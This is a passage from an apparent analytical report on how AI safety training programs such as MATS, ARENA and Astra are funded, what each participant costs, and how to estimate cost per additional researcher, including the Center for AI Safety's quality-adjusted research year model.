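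But these totals cover the whole field, and little of the new money may reach training programs. The OpenAI Foundation's priorities, for example, are biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the older small funders, is closing, and its parent organization has started a Transformative AI Fund that will also support field-building.

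Companies give independent programs much less than they spend on their own. MATS estimates that the product access OpenAI donated in March 2026 was worth $120,000 and that the credits Google donated in late 2025 were worth $100,000. Anthropic's pilot offered each fellow about $115,000 in stipend and research costs, and its current terms are slightly more generous. If all of its roughly 200 fellows had similar terms and used their full budgets, Anthropic has spent more than $23 million on them, more than MATS raised in 2025.

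Governments mostly fund people who can already do research. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, which has £27 million from public, corporate and philanthropic partners and has chosen its first 60 grant recipients. A fellow might apply for one of these grants after finishing a training program, but the grants do not replace the program's own funding.

### What dependence on one funder does

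Kairos thanks Coefficient, a funder, for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its new plans. Coefficient employs 13 of the 34 strategy and governance mentors listed on the *Astra Fellowship* page, and it also trains junior grantmakers through MATS.

There are good reasons for this. Coefficient sees the budgets and results of many programs, so it may notice a shortage before any one of them does, and it badly needs more grantmakers. But if it misjudges what the field needs, many programs can make the same mistake. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the field now had a greater shortage of generalists than of researchers, and several programs have since shifted toward generalists. They may all be right, but because they share a funder, their agreement is not independent evidence that they are.

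The shortage of grantmakers probably affects which programs get money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient, predicts that a new grantmaker will move more than $30 million in the first year, or about $15,000 per working hour. Someone with that workload has a strong reason to prefer one large grant to many small ones. According to the *Bulletin*'s figures, Coefficient's 226 public grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, while the 234 from Manifund, a platform where individuals choose grants, averaged about $26,000. A program that can expand quickly therefore suits Coefficient better than one meant to stay small.

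Small funders can still be the first to back a new research group. In August 2023, four people gave $143,000 through Manifund to start Timaeus, which was founded by MATS alumni. Timaeus later merged with another organization, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* values the original stake at $7.6 million based on that grant, as if Timaeus were a startup that had raised a new round. This is a reasonable way to show that Manifund found something early, but it is weak evidence that the research was worth $160 million, because the valuation depends on one funder's opinion.

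Programs that depend on a single funder also have less incentive to publish evaluations. In reply to the 2026 audit of 17 programs, Ryan Kidd of MATS suggested that AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment because its fundraising was going badly, and that better-funded programs had less reason to do so. That seems right, because a program whose main donor has already reviewed it privately gains little money from a public report and may lose some if the result is disappointing.

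Because funding is so concentrated, the problem would be fairly easy to fix. Coefficient could require every program it funds to report the same outcomes, along with response rates, 18 months after each cohort. After reviewing another set of career programs, Coefficient said it was considering a project to set clearer standards for tracking outcomes. One commenter on the audit also wanted it to publish its own estimates for grants over $10 million, which would take less work than a new study.

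### Cost per participant

A participant's stipend and computing budget are usually public, but the cost of staff and offices is not. Under the terms Anthropic advertised in 2026, a fellow receives a stipend of about $67,000 over four months and up to $60,000 for computing. An Astra fellow receives $42,000 over five months, and those doing experiments on AI models also get about $75,000 for computing. Fellows in strategy and governance get no computing budget, so they cost Astra much less.

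The best available way to estimate ARENA's cost per participant is to divide a grant by the number of people it trained. Open Philanthropy announced a 2025 grant of £817,200. It later raised this to £845,790 (about $1.04 million), according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)*, which copies the funder's database. Open Philanthropy did not specify in the announcement which courses the money was for. ARENA held two courses that year, ARENA 5.0 with 28 participants and ARENA 6.0 with 27. If the grant paid for both and nothing else, each place cost about £15,400 ($19,000). If it also paid for the 29 people in ARENA 7.0 early the next year, each cost about £10,100.

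Open Philanthropy's previous grant to ARENA, £245,895 in July 2024, works out to a lower figure of about £7,500 per participant if it covered only the 33 people in ARENA 4.0. Either the course became more expensive or the two grants covered different things. ARENA pays for travel and housing but gives no stipends, so it should cost much less than a fellowship on any of these assumptions.

In late 2025, Kidd told potential donors that each additional MATS fellow costs $40,800. This marginal cost may leave out staff and offices that MATS would pay for anyway, and it probably leaves out the extension. On the autumn 2026 terms, six more months cost about $94,000 in stipend and computing. If 75% of fellows stay that long, the extension adds about $71,000 per starting fellow, for a total of roughly $111,000. Dividing the $20.9 million that MATS raised in 2025 by 200 fellows a year gives a similar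 figure, $104,000, although some of that money was probably for later years.

| Program | Cost per participant | Main things left out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | $600 to $3,000 | Stipends, participants' time |
| ARENA, 2025 | About $19,000, if the grant covered two courses | Any other income, participants' lost pay |
| MATS, main program | $40,800 | Probably fixed costs and the extension |
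| MATS with the average extension | About $111,000 | Probably fixed costs |
| Astra, experimental research | About $117,000 | Staff, office |
| Anthropic | About $127,000 | Staff, office, benefits |

The figures for Astra, Anthropic and the MATS extension include each fellow's full computing budget. Most MATS fellows spend far less than that, so the real costs could be tens of thousands of dollars lower.

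No program in the table counts its mentors' time as a cost, but even a rough estimate is more realistic than zero. The median MATS mentor estimated that research management saved them four hours, worth $3,000, which implies about $750 an hour. At that rate, the usual two hours of mentoring a week for 12 weeks cost about $18,000 per fellow, almost half of what MATS pays for an additional fellow.

### From a participant to an additional researcher

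A cheap program is not necessarily a cheap way to add researchers to the field. To compare programs, it helps to split the success rate in Arb Research's formula for AI Safety Camp into two parts:

cost per additional researcher = cost per participant / (*e* × *c*)

Here *e* is the share of participants who enter the field, and *c* is the share of those entrants who would have stayed out without the program. If a program costs $10,000 per participant, half of its participants enter the field, and a fifth of those entrants would otherwise have stayed out, it adds one researcher for every ten participants, at a cost of $100,000.

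The example below compares a bootcamp that costs $19,000 with a fellowship that costs $117,000. For the fellowship, *e* might be 80%, since Constellation says that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full time in AI safety. ARENA's figures do not give a usable *e* for the bootcamp. On the last day of ARENA 7.0, 28 of the 29 participants were in hiring processes, applying for safety jobs or planning to apply, but it was too early to tell how many would get one. The example assumes 40% for the bootcamp.

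| Entrants who would otherwise have stayed out (*c*) | Bootcamp, cost per additional researcher | Fellowship, cost per additional researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $475,000 | $1,460,000 |
| 25% | $190,000 | $585,000 |
| 50% | $95,000 | $293,000 |
| 90% | $53,000 | $163,000 |

If *c* is the same for both programs, the bootcamp costs about a third as much per additional researcher. But if *c* is 10% for the bootcamp and 50% for the fellowship, the bootcamp costs $475,000 per additional researcher and the fellowship $293,000. The fellowship costs less whenever its *c* is more than about three times the bootcamp's.

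Nobody has measured *c* for any of these programs. BlueDot's data on its 2022 course suggest a value of less than about 19%, but that estimate relies on applicants' stated intentions. It is unclear whether fellowships or bootcamps should have the higher value, because many fellows might have found another way into the field, but bootcamp participants could have worked through the same exercises at home.

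The comparison also depends on whether a funder counts Astra's computing budget as a cost of training. Fellows use that budget for research, and an employer would have had to pay for the same experiments. If the funder counts only the $42,000 stipend, the fellowship's cost at a *c* of 50% falls from $293,000 to $105,000, close to the bootcamp's $95,000.

Many people attend more than one program, which makes each program's cost per new researcher look lower than it is. Someone who attends ARENA and then MATS, with an average extension, costs funders about $130,000. If both programs count that person as an additional researcher, the field seems to have gained two researchers at $65,000 each. ML4Good's published cost per outcome has the same limitation. Evaluators could count each person once by assessing several programs together.

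### The Center for AI Safety's model

The formula treats every new researcher as equally valuable. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, tried to account for differences between researchers in an earlier model of programs for students. Its unit was the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of work by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at peak productivity, doing research as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them).

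For each participant, the model estimates

QARYs = *s* × *a* × sum over a career of (labor × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

where *s* adjusts for the type of job and *a* for ability. The Center calculated this with and without the program, and the difference was the benefit. In its simplest example, ten undergraduates each have a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would work for 58 years. Without the program, they would do nothing relevant to safety. Each therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and a $200,000 program adds 11.6.

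The full model discounts later research by 20% a year, so work done ten years from now counts less than a sixth as much as work done today. This lowers the estimated value of programs for younger students.

| Program or grant | Cost | QARYs added | Cost per QARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | $209,000 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | $52,000 |
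| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | $7,000 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | $2,900 |
| A very able scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | $6,000 |
| A very able PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | $29,000 |

The model's main strength is that it includes what participants would have done otherwise and shows every step. Its weakness is its inputs, most of which the Center described as second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought" and later adjusted to be consistent. The Center had not discussed the Atlas figures with that program's main organizers, and it left out any benefit of Atlas other than technical safety research.

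One commenter asked where the values for ability and job type came from, and which inputs were based on evidence from the programs and which on the Center's own opinions. Another was puzzled that one year of a scientist's work could be worth 84 years of research. The Center had assumed that this scientist was ten times as able as average and worked on a topic ten times as relevant as the standard one, which gives 100 years before discounting. If the topic were assumed to be only twice as relevant, the discounted result would be about 17 years.

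The values for job type matter just as much. The model counts a professor as ten scientists and an engineer as a tenth of one. If everyone who entered the field from the bootcamp became an engineer, and everyone from the fellowship became a scientist, the bootcamp's cost at a *c* of 50% would rise from $95,000 to $950,000 for the equivalent of one scientist, while the fellowship's would stay at $293,000. An organization with plenty of research ideas but nobody to build the experiments would have good reason to reject that weighting.
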